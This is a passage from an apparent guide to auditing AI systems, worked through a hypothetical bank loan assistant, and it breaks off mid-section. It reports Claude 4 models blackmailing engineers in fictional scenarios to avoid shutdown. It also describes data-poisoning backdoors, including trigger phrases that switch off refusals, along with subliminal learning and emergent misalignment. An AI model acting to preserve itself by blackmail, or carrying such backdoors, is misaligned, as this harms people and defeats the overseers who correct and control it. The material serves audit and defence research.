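Citations are worth auditing because they determine where users can go to check an answer. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. This figure is not an error rate, because such programs make mistakes and an article written by AI isn't necessarily wrong.

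Nguyen and colleagues collected 15,942 citations in June and July 2026 from the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and from Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. Ten websites accounted for 43.6% of the citations in English. The researchers then sent the same questions to the three companies' models through their APIs.

| English-language citations | Websites cited by the product | Websites cited through the API |
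|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and gpt-5.4-mini | 641 | 21 |
| Google AI Overview and gemini-3.5-flash | 468 | 457 |
| Perplexity and Sonar | 221 | 174 |

Commercial health sites supplied 22.7% of ChatGPT's citations and none of those from gpt-5.4-mini through the API. An auditor who tested only the API would have concluded that OpenAI's system never sends people to such sites. Much of the difference in the number of citations came from whether the model searched, which can depend on how a test is worded. The API model searched for 19% of the plain English questions, but for 99% when the researchers added "List your sources."

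The comparison can't isolate the effect of the software around the model, because none of the companies discloses which model its free product uses. The researchers chose gpt-5.4-mini as a plausible stand-in, and admit it was probably a weaker match than the other two.

Tannenbaum's larger dataset, nearly 35,000 observations of GPT and Gemini, is the most relevant to the loan question because it concerns recommendations. When neither a brand's name nor its website appeared in the visible searches and links, GPT mentioned the brand in 2.8% of answers and Gemini in 3.8%. When the answer cited the brand's website but no search had named the brand, the figures were 49.0% and 58.4%. Popular brands probably get more citations and more recommendations anyway, but the gap stayed above 40 percentage points when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same question. But a model might choose a brand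 first and then add a link to it. Only an experiment that adds or removes the page could show that the page caused the recommendation.

### The Pravda network dispute

The longest public argument about retrieval concerns a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. The sites republish and translate articles from pro-Kremlin sources, about 3.6 million of them in 2024. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard tested 15 false claims, and the chatbots debunked them in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%.

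NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" and flooding web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and for training. These problems differ because false articles in the training data can change the model's weights, so it may repeat their claims even without a search. When the articles appear only in search results, the model repeats claims from the pages it retrieves and may stop once better pages are available.

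Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that anyone had successfully "groomed" language models by planting false claims in their training data. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. All 34 came from the ten narrowly worded questions rather than the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots were running into data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little.

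They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and the studies covered different sets of chatbots. The 5% is also less precise than a figure based on 416 different questions, because the 416 answers came from asking 13 questions 32 times each.

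Neither study could distinguish the effects of poisoned training data from those of sparse search results, because both judged answers from finished products without search logs, and neither compared the same model with search on and off. The Pravda references clustered on obscure topics, which fits both explanations. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced such references on all kinds of questions, but false training data should also have the most influence on obscure topics, where there is little other training data.

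In Alyukov and colleagues' figures, almost all the Pravda references came from Copilot, whereas about 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 false answers must have come from elsewhere, such as a page the chatbot didn't cite, another website, the training data or invention. Data voids explain the links well but are a less certain explanation for the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out invention, or a campaign that deliberately targets gaps in search results.

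Later audits produced very different rates, largely because they asked different questions:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in July 2026. Six chatbots correctly debunked false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.
- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six supported claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on sites that look credible, so that chatbots find it when they search.
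- The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, announced in December that a larger, automated audit had found much less Kremlin propaganda than earlier work suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. They blame the earlier results mainly on small numbers of questions.

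Propaganda is therefore unlikely to appear in answers to ordinary questions about the war, but may well appear in answers about obscure rumours. This supports the view that thin coverage matters, but doesn't show whether the false claim came from a fetched page or from the model's weights.

A company could check whether its own system's false answers came from search results. For each false answer, it would need a log of the searches, the pages fetched and the text passed to the model. If none of that text contained the false claim, the search results didn't supply it. The company could then run four tests.

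| Test | Result if search is the source | Result if training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | The claim mostly disappears | The claim persists |
| Leave search on but block the network's articles, including copies on other sites | The claim mostly disappears | The claim persists |
| Ask about a claim that first appeared after training ended | The model can repeat it | The model shouldn't know it |
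| Train a second model without the network's articles | Little changes | The claim becomes less common |

The first test needs a control, because a model may go along with a leading question. The tester can invent false claims that nobody has published and ask about them in the same way. If the model accepts those just as often, its agreement with the Kremlin's claims isn't evidence of poisoned training.

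The last test is expensive, but developers can at least search their training data for the network's articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's websites from a multilingual model's data before training, which shows that such a check is practical. The paper doesn't measure how much harm the articles would have done, because that would require training a second model with them included.

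### Repeating a retrieval audit

Repeating an audit may give different results because the web has changed. A fact-check may have filled a data void, or a site may have disappeared. Disclosing the results can also change how the systems respond. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad summaries, Bing stopped giving summaries for those questions, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Retesting with the same questions would overstate the systems' overall improvement, so auditors should withhold some questions for later tests.

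Chance adds further variation. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's verdict on a false claim differed between runs 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues asked each question five times, but ChatGPT's average of 32 citations per English answer still depended heavily on a few answers with very long citation lists. Leaving out the data collected by one of the seven people involved could move that average to as low as 24 or as high as 39.

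The user's location, language and history can also affect what a system retrieves. Nguyen and colleagues had annotators log out and, where possible, use private browsing. This reduces personalisation but may not show what a paying customer sees. All the annotators were in the United States, and their IP addresses could have influenced the results. NPR cites a study in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

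Permissions inside a company also affect what a search can find. A bank's index may contain documents that only staff can open, or offers that only some customers can see. If the auditor uses a staff account, the search may find a rival's leaflet that no customer's search could return. Joshi and colleagues run every follow-up search with the original user's permissions, which also prevents the audit from exposing documents to people who shouldn't see them.

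For the loan assistant, the frozen copy of the index from the first day of the audit avoids most of these problems if the auditor also saves the search settings and each test account's permissions. A second auditor can then run the same 200 questions against the same documents, as long as any live web search is switched off. The auditor should also repeat a sample of the questions on the live system, because the bank may have added rivals' loans to the index or removed them since making the copy.

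## Examining fine-tuning data and training records

In the invented retrieval test, the auditor gave the loan assistant balanced passages about two equally good loans, and it chose the bank's loan 55% of the time. If the system prompt doesn't explain the five percentage points above an even split, the fine-tuning may. The contractor that fine-tuned the model should have kept records of the training, and an auditor can read most of them without special tools. But the training examples that caused the preference may be rare, missing from the files the contractor hands over, or impossible to recognise by reading.

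### What to request

| Record | How it shapes the model | What to check for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: questions with model answers | The model learns to imitate the answers | Do they recommend the bank's loan when a cheaper one exists? |
| Preference pairs: two answers to one question, with the better one marked | Answers like the winner become more likely | Does the answer that names a rival keep losing? |
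| Reward rules | They score answers that the model writes itself during training | Can an answer earn points in a way that only the bank's loans allow? |
| Instructions to human raters | They decide which answers win | Do they ask raters to favour mentions of the bank's products? |
| Filtering code | It decides which records the model never sees | Does it drop answers that name competitors? |
| Run logs | They list the files, settings and number of training steps | Do they match the files supplied? |
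| Checkpoints: copies of the weights saved during training | They don't shape the model, but they help to date a change | At what stage did the favouritism appear? |

The auditor needs the raw data as well as the filtered file. Suppose a cautious lawyer had the contractor delete every answer containing a competitor's brand name. None of the remaining records would be slanted on its own, but the file would contain no recommendations of a competitor.

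Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the behaviour may not be written down in any dataset. The model writes its own answers, the reward rules score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose an answer earns a point when the customer clicks "apply now", and only the bank's loans have that button. The model would learn to recommend the bank's loans, even though the training prompts are ordinary customers' questions and nobody wrote an example or instruction to that effect. Thumbs-up ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users in much the same way. An auditor should ask for saved samples of the model's answers, with their scores, from several stages of training. If the contractor didn't keep any, the auditor can write pairs of answers that differ only in the lender and run them through the reward rules.

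### Reading 60,000 records

The reading itself can go in five steps:

1. **Provenance check.** Establish where each record came from, who or what wrote it, and under what instructions.
2. **Random sample.** Read enough records to estimate how common each kind is.
3. **Targeted search.** Look for the bank's products, rivals' names, words such as "cheapest", and complaint reference numbers.
4. **Clustering.** Have software group records with similar meanings, then read a few from every group, including the small ones.
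5. **Comparison with the stated policy.** Turn the bank's promise into a yes-or-no question (does this answer recommend the bank's loan over a cheaper one?) and apply it to every relevant record.

Random sampling alone misses rare records. Suppose the contractor supplies 60,000 records and 30 of them are slanted towards the bank (invented figures, for a slightly larger set than in the earlier example). The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of the 30 is

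$$\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{60{,}000}\right)^{30}\approx 0.60$$

The auditor would have to read about 5,700 records to cut that chance to 5%. If a sample of 1,000 contains no slanted records, the auditor can still be 95% confident that fewer than about 180 of the 60,000 are slanted. Searching for records that mention both the bank and a rival might find most of the 30 slanted records, and clustering might show that the rest came from one batch of sales calls.

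Language models can do some of this reading. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether someone had fine-tuned a model for harmful use. The agent could view records one at a time, or get a summary that other models had built from summaries of every chunk of the data. It could also question the model before and after fine-tuning. They tested eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times with every combination of tools.

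| What the agent could use | AUROC | Harmful cases caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Both | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| All tools, including summaries and running code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Reading the data was much more useful than questioning the models without it. A few audits could change the figures in the last column, because each combination had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. Without the ability to run code, the 56.2% fell to 4.2%, but when the researchers allowed 5% false alarms, both versions scored about 60%. When the agent had only the data, it struggled most with harmful records that made up a small part of the set, were in cipher, or looked harmless. An agent auditing the loan assistant would also need the bank's policy, because a general safety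 check wouldn't recognise a slanted recommendation as harmful.

### Whether the files are complete

The contractor might leave out the 30 records, by accident or on purpose. The auditor can compare the size of the supplied file with the run log. If the log shows 5,625 steps of 32 records each, the model processed 180,000 records, or three passes through 60,000 (again, invented figures). If it shows 5,700 steps, about 800 records are missing or the extra steps need another explanation. But leaving out 30 records would change the count by only about three steps, and swapping them for harmless ones wouldn't change it at all. The auditor can also run the filtering code on the raw data to see whether it produces the supplied file.

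*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a stricter procedure called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the training data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then makes four checks.

1. **Order.** Before training, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the order of the records and, for a new model, the starting weights. Any change to the data would give a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find another dataset later that fits the same checkpoints.
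2. **Memorisation.** A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, the verifier calculates

$$M(d,W)=\mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[L(d',W)\big]-L(d,W)$$

   where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and the average is over texts $d'$ held out of training. $M$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the record's turn.
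3. **Weight changes.** An unusually large change between two checkpoints may mean that the developer joined two training runs together or trained on extra data.
4. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats a suspicious stretch of training and checks that it ends close to the next checkpoint.

The memorisation and order checks take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data, and retraining takes additional compute. On a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the memorisation check could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the records it claimed to have used.

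Hidden additions are much harder to detect, because a verifier can't test memorisation of records it has never seen. Retraining exposed fairly large additions, but Choi and colleagues say their method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places and can't yet detect planted backdoors. Thirty hidden loan records would probably go undetected. The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data and weights, and to fix the order of the training data in advance, so a contractor that finished training a model last year without fixing the order can't use the method for that model. Nor does it work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known beforehand.

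Choi and colleagues rule out repeating a whole training run as too expensive for large models. Fine-tuning on 60,000 short records is a far smaller job, and an auditor with the base model could probably repeat it several times. As an invented example, suppose that with the same prompt and passages, the repeated versions favour the bank's loan in 4–6% of answers and the deployed model in 15%. Then either the files are incomplete or the contractor did some training it hasn't disclosed. Matching rates would be weaker evidence that the disclosure is complete, since different data can produce the same rate.

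Cryptography may eventually let auditors check the data without seeing it. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that ties a model to approved datasets without the heavy computation of proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly ties a fine-tuned model to a declared dataset and policy. With either method, someone still has to read the data and decide whether it is slanted.

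### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

A dataset can teach a model something that auditors would not find even by reading all of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of numbers with a "teacher" model that preferred owls, then trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend) could spread in the same way.

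In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. They told the teacher in its system prompt to love an animal, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. In one Qwen model, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 19.9% when they tested the student with ChatGPT's system prompt instead of its usual one, and 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect was usually strongest when LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, changed the model by a moderate amount, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

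They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That seems right for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Other follow-ups are mixed:

- *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma but found essentially none in Ministral.
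- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number sequences carried no preference between OLMo and Qwen models. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary text did carry a trait from one architecture to another.
- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait may miss the change.
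- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), from October, found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, and describes a way to identify and block it without harming the student's performance.

These experiments mostly concern simple traits such as favourite animals, a limitation the original researchers acknowledge, according to Nature Asia. Still, if the contractor used a language model to write the loan examples, the auditor should ask which model and what its system prompt said. The most worrying case is a teacher model that was told to promote the bank and shares the student's base model. Deleting every mention of the bank from the teacher's output might not stop the student from learning to favour it.

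### Narrow data with broad effects

An auditor may also recognise a fault in the data but underestimate how far its effects will spread. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) restates their results as 20% misaligned answers on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. When the researchers changed the questions in the data to request the same code for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. An auditor who read only the answers in the two datasets could easily have judged them equally dangerous.

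*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the closest case to the loan assistant. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A mild preference for one bank's loans is less serious than reckless advice and may not affect answers on other subjects in the same way, but an auditor who finds slanted records should test the assistant on those subjects too.

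Researchers still disagree about the cause. The persona study suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a pattern already present in the model. Removing that pattern from one Qwen model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies across questions and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear. The same training records may therefore harm one base model more than another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the effect as robust across model families but the explanation as open. It also warns that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so two auditors who report different rates may have seen the same behaviour.

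### How few documents can poison a model

Even a small share of bad records, such as 30 out of 60,000 (0.05%), may affect a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give a reason to count bad records instead of calculating their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

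Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned records largely determined whether this worked, even as they increased the clean records from 1,000 to 100,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so an auditor who examined only outputs would be unlikely to notice the poisoning.

None of this shows that 30 slanted loan records would be enough. The planted behaviours were simple, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Further clean training also weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether poison from a model's original training survives the realistic safety training that follows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) discusses a poisoning method called Infusion, which alters existing training examples instead of adding new ones. Infusion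 changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effect on language models faded with longer training.

### Good examples that improve only the test

A dataset full of exemplary answers can be misleading too. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on automated audits of other situations.

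A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did better. Three million tokens of it improved the test score as much as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the wider audit. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. The changes were small, and a human reader might well have approved both versions, but when the researchers left out this step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

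Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in the training data. Most of the safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. Their evidence is partly indirect, since better data could also have overridden a bad influence elsewhere. But the improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, which suggests that this stage wasn't pushing the model toward such behavior.

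A search for bad records would not have found that gap, so an auditor has to list the situations the system will face and count the examples of each. The loan data might contain 9,000 questions about one lender and only 12 that compare several (invented figures), which would leave the model with little practice at the task the bank advertises. The auditor should also check whether the data contains questions like those in the audit. If it does, a good score on them may be weak evidence of how well the system answers other questions.

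### Tracing an answer back to its examples

Training data attribution tries to identify the examples that produced a particular answer. The most direct way is to remove one example, train again and see what changes, but for the loan assistant that would mean 60,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

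Here $z$ is a training example and $z'$ is the answer under investigation. Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that text. $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. The score is high when learning from $z$ also makes $z'$ more likely. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. $H$ is also so large that researchers have to approximate it.

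In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text with some sentences removed, such as all those containing a certain grammatical pattern. They then took the cases that only the first model got right and checked whether the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern.

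With the best method, 86% of the top ten results contained the relevant pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For two other patterns the figure was at most 51%, and for reflexives such as "himself" it was 30%. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten results contained the relevant pair of names. Many of the others were related to the answer. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, a high-scoring sentence might mention only Paris.

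If larger models behave similarly, a search for the records behind the loan assistant's favouritism might return many that mention the bank without recommending it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attribution could lead to "unwarranted blame". *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the further risk that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An auditor should therefore name the method before running it.

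According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers usually score data attribution methods either by whether they rank known supporting examples first or by whether they predict how models trained on other subsets of the data will behave. The second test is more relevant to an audit, because a record can be about the right subject without having changed the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

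Retraining can confirm a suspicion about which records shaped a model's behavior, but it can take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for its retraining checks. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in this study, removing the most influential sentences hurt a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. The auditor of the loan assistant could run a smaller version of this test by removing the 200 highest-scoring records, fine-tuning again, and comparing the result with a run that leaves out 200 random records.

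### What an outsider can test

The consumer group can't read any of these records unless a court orders the bank to let the group's experts inspect them. The group may still want to know whether the model was trained on a particular set of documents, such as customers' complaint files.

Membership inference, the traditional approach, tests whether a model predicts a text better than expected, which suggests that the text was in its training data. But a text can also be easy to predict because it is simple. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on paraphrases of real conversations between patients and doctors. They then compared the model's scores for the real conversations with its scores for conversations ChatGPT had written, which were not in its training data. A lower score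 is meant to indicate training data, but the real conversations averaged 0.411 and ChatGPT's averaged 0.115. The test also ranked the two sets wrongly when the fine-tuning data was not paraphrased.

When the seen and unseen texts were both Delaware court judgments, the AUROC ranged from about 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the reference texts the test used. Even a striking score is hard to interpret without the score the same text would get from a model that hadn't trained on it, and outsiders rarely have such a model. Many versions of the test also need token probabilities.

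Huang and colleagues propose the Distribution Provenance Audit, which needs only the model's answers and compares whole collections of text.

1. The auditor gives the model blank or neutral prompts, so as not to steer it towards the suspected data, and saves what it writes.
2. Software makes small random changes to the meaning of those outputs and turns them into new prompts. It repeats this until it has about 2,000 outputs.
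3. The auditor compares the outputs with about 2,000 of the data owner's records, giving extra weight to words that are unusually common in each collection.

The similarity score is

$$\Delta=\frac{m}{e^{k\gamma}}$$

where $m$ measures similarity of meaning from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ measures the difference in word choice, and $k$ sets how heavily that difference counts. In one test, a Llama model had trained on medical articles. Its outputs scored 0.837 for meaning against those articles, with a divisor of 1.049, so $\Delta$ was 0.798. Against medical flashcards it hadn't trained on, the meaning score was still 0.757, but the divisor was 2.535, and $\Delta$ fell to 0.299.

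The null hypothesis is that $\Delta$ is no higher than 0.5. To test it, the auditor repeatedly draws new samples from both collections, recalculates the score, and rejects the hypothesis only if the lower 95% confidence bound is above 0.5. The weakest true match had an interval from 0.513 to 0.602, which was just high enough to reject the hypothesis. The strongest false match had an interval from 0.462 to 0.526, so the verdict was "insufficient evidence", which doesn't rule out a match.

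Huang and colleagues tested the method on three open models and three pairs of medical or legal datasets, including cases where the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed it through a teacher model. On average, it detected 95.62% of the cases where a model had been trained on the data, with 4.38% false positives. It also worked on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. The method would probably be less accurate on a new case, because they chose the thresholds using results from the same datasets and averaged over the range of thresholds that worked well.

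The audit can also leak information about the training data. The extraction step recovered more than 20% of the personal details in some training data. The score was highest when the reference collection had the same proportions of Delaware and Arizona judgments as the training data, so someone could also use it to estimate how a company had mixed its sources. If the loan assistant was trained on real customers' conversations, the consumer group could obtain those customers' private information.

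### Whether similar text proves use

A high score can identify the kind of text a model trained on, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on a particular dataset. In Huang and colleagues' results, one Qwen model scored 0.718 against the medical conversations it had trained on and 0.694 against other conversations from the same website that were not in its training data. The test counts both as matches by design, because an owner whose data has leaked may not know which part the trainer took.

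That may be enough if the owner is the only possible source, but not if, for example, a broker sold the same sales-call transcripts to several lenders, or two banks hired the same firm to write their scripts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence becomes weak or useless when two datasets are statistically alike, or when the disputed data is a small part of a larger mixture. To show that a company used a specific copy, the owner needs something unique to that copy, such as its typing errors, invented entries planted in advance, or a log showing who downloaded the file. An owner can't plant entries in data that has already leaked, and paraphrasing may remove any that were planted earlier.

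The consumer group would first need a reference collection for the complaint files, perhaps complaints that customers had kept copies of. Those would probably resemble complaints to any other bank, and a few dozen files among 60,000 records would be too small a share to detect. The group would do better to look for passages from real complaints in the assistant's answers.

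## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the contractor has deleted the loan examples or won't hand them over, the auditor may still be able to run both the loan assistant's model and its base model. Comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed is called model diffing. It narrows the search for a cause, because fine-tuning can't have caused a behavior that the base model shows to the same degree.

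An auditor can start by asking both models the same questions. In the invented retrieval test, the assistant chose the bank's loan 55% of the time when two loans were equally good. If the base model chooses it 50% of the time with the same prompt and passages, the fine-tuning probably taught the preference. The auditor would need about 1,600 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small. But this method only works for changes the auditor already suspects, and fine-tuning may have taught the model other habits too. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested did little better than chance when it could only question the two models. Most diffing methods try to reveal what changed without requiring the auditor to suspect it first.

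### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the Activation Difference Lens, a four-step method that needs the activations of both models.

1. **Read.** Give both models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which needn't have anything to do with the fine-tuning.
2. **Subtract and average.** At a layer halfway through each model, record the activations for the first five tokens of every text. For each position $j$, average the difference over all $N$ texts:

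$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

At position $j$ of text $n$, the list of activations is $h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j}$ in the fine-tuned model and $h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}$ in the base model. Both models read the same words, so subtracting $h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}$ from $h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j}$ largely cancels the effect of the words, and averaging the difference over many texts gives what fine-tuning adds whatever the text is about. To translate this average difference into words, an auditor inserts it into the model while it reads a prompt that repeats words in a simple pattern. The model tends to complete the pattern with a word related to the inserted numbers. A cruder alternative, the logit lens, puts the difference straight through the model's last step, which turns activations into logits. The auditor can also steer the fine-tuned model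 by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answers everyday requests, to see what the answers drift towards. Software searches for the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

One of their test models had been trained on risky financial advice. Step 3 produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". In step 4, they asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the answer turned to tripling the risk for higher returns.

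The researchers tested the method on 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on invented documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice that caused emergent misalignment, and six on a guessing game in which the model keeps a word secret. The last had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

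| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The lens results and 5 questions to both models | 91% of models | 30% |
| The lens results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models and no lens results | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, the agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the topic, such as cake baking, without identifying any false fact. The equivalent for the loan assistant would be finding that its training concerned loans, which the auditor already knows. The auditor needs to know which lender the training favoured, and the agent reached that level of detail for fewer than a third of the test models.

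Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. When the researchers cancelled the difference inside three of the models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

This would also explain why the traces weaken when the training data is more varied. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten false-fact documents noticeably reduced them. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The kind of broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A contractor who added general conversations to the loan data, perhaps to preserve the model's other skills, could therefore have unintentionally made a slant harder to find.

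### Diff Mining

A method from August 2026 copes better with mixed data and needs less access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of the two models and never look at their activations. For each token $v$ that could follow a context $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^{v}(x)=\ell^{v}_{\text{FT}}(x)-\ell^{v}_{\text{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell^{v}_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model's logit for the token and $\ell^{v}_{\text{B}}$ is the base model's. Suppose the bank's loan is called HomePlus (the name and the figures here are invented). After the words "The weather in", the base model gives "HomePlus" a logit of −4.0 and the fine-tuned model gives it −3.2, so the difference is +0.8. Neither model is at all likely to write "HomePlus" there, and someone reading their answers would see nothing. But fine-tuning has made it about 2.2 times as likely, relative to a token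 whose logit hasn't changed.

One such difference could be an accident, so the second stage counts how often each token is among the $K$ largest increases. In a toy vocabulary of five tokens, with $K=2$:

| Token | "The weather in" | "She opened the" | "In 1998, a" | Times in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomePlus | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.6 | 3 |
| loan | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 2 |
| rain | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
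| door | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| the | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The score for each token is

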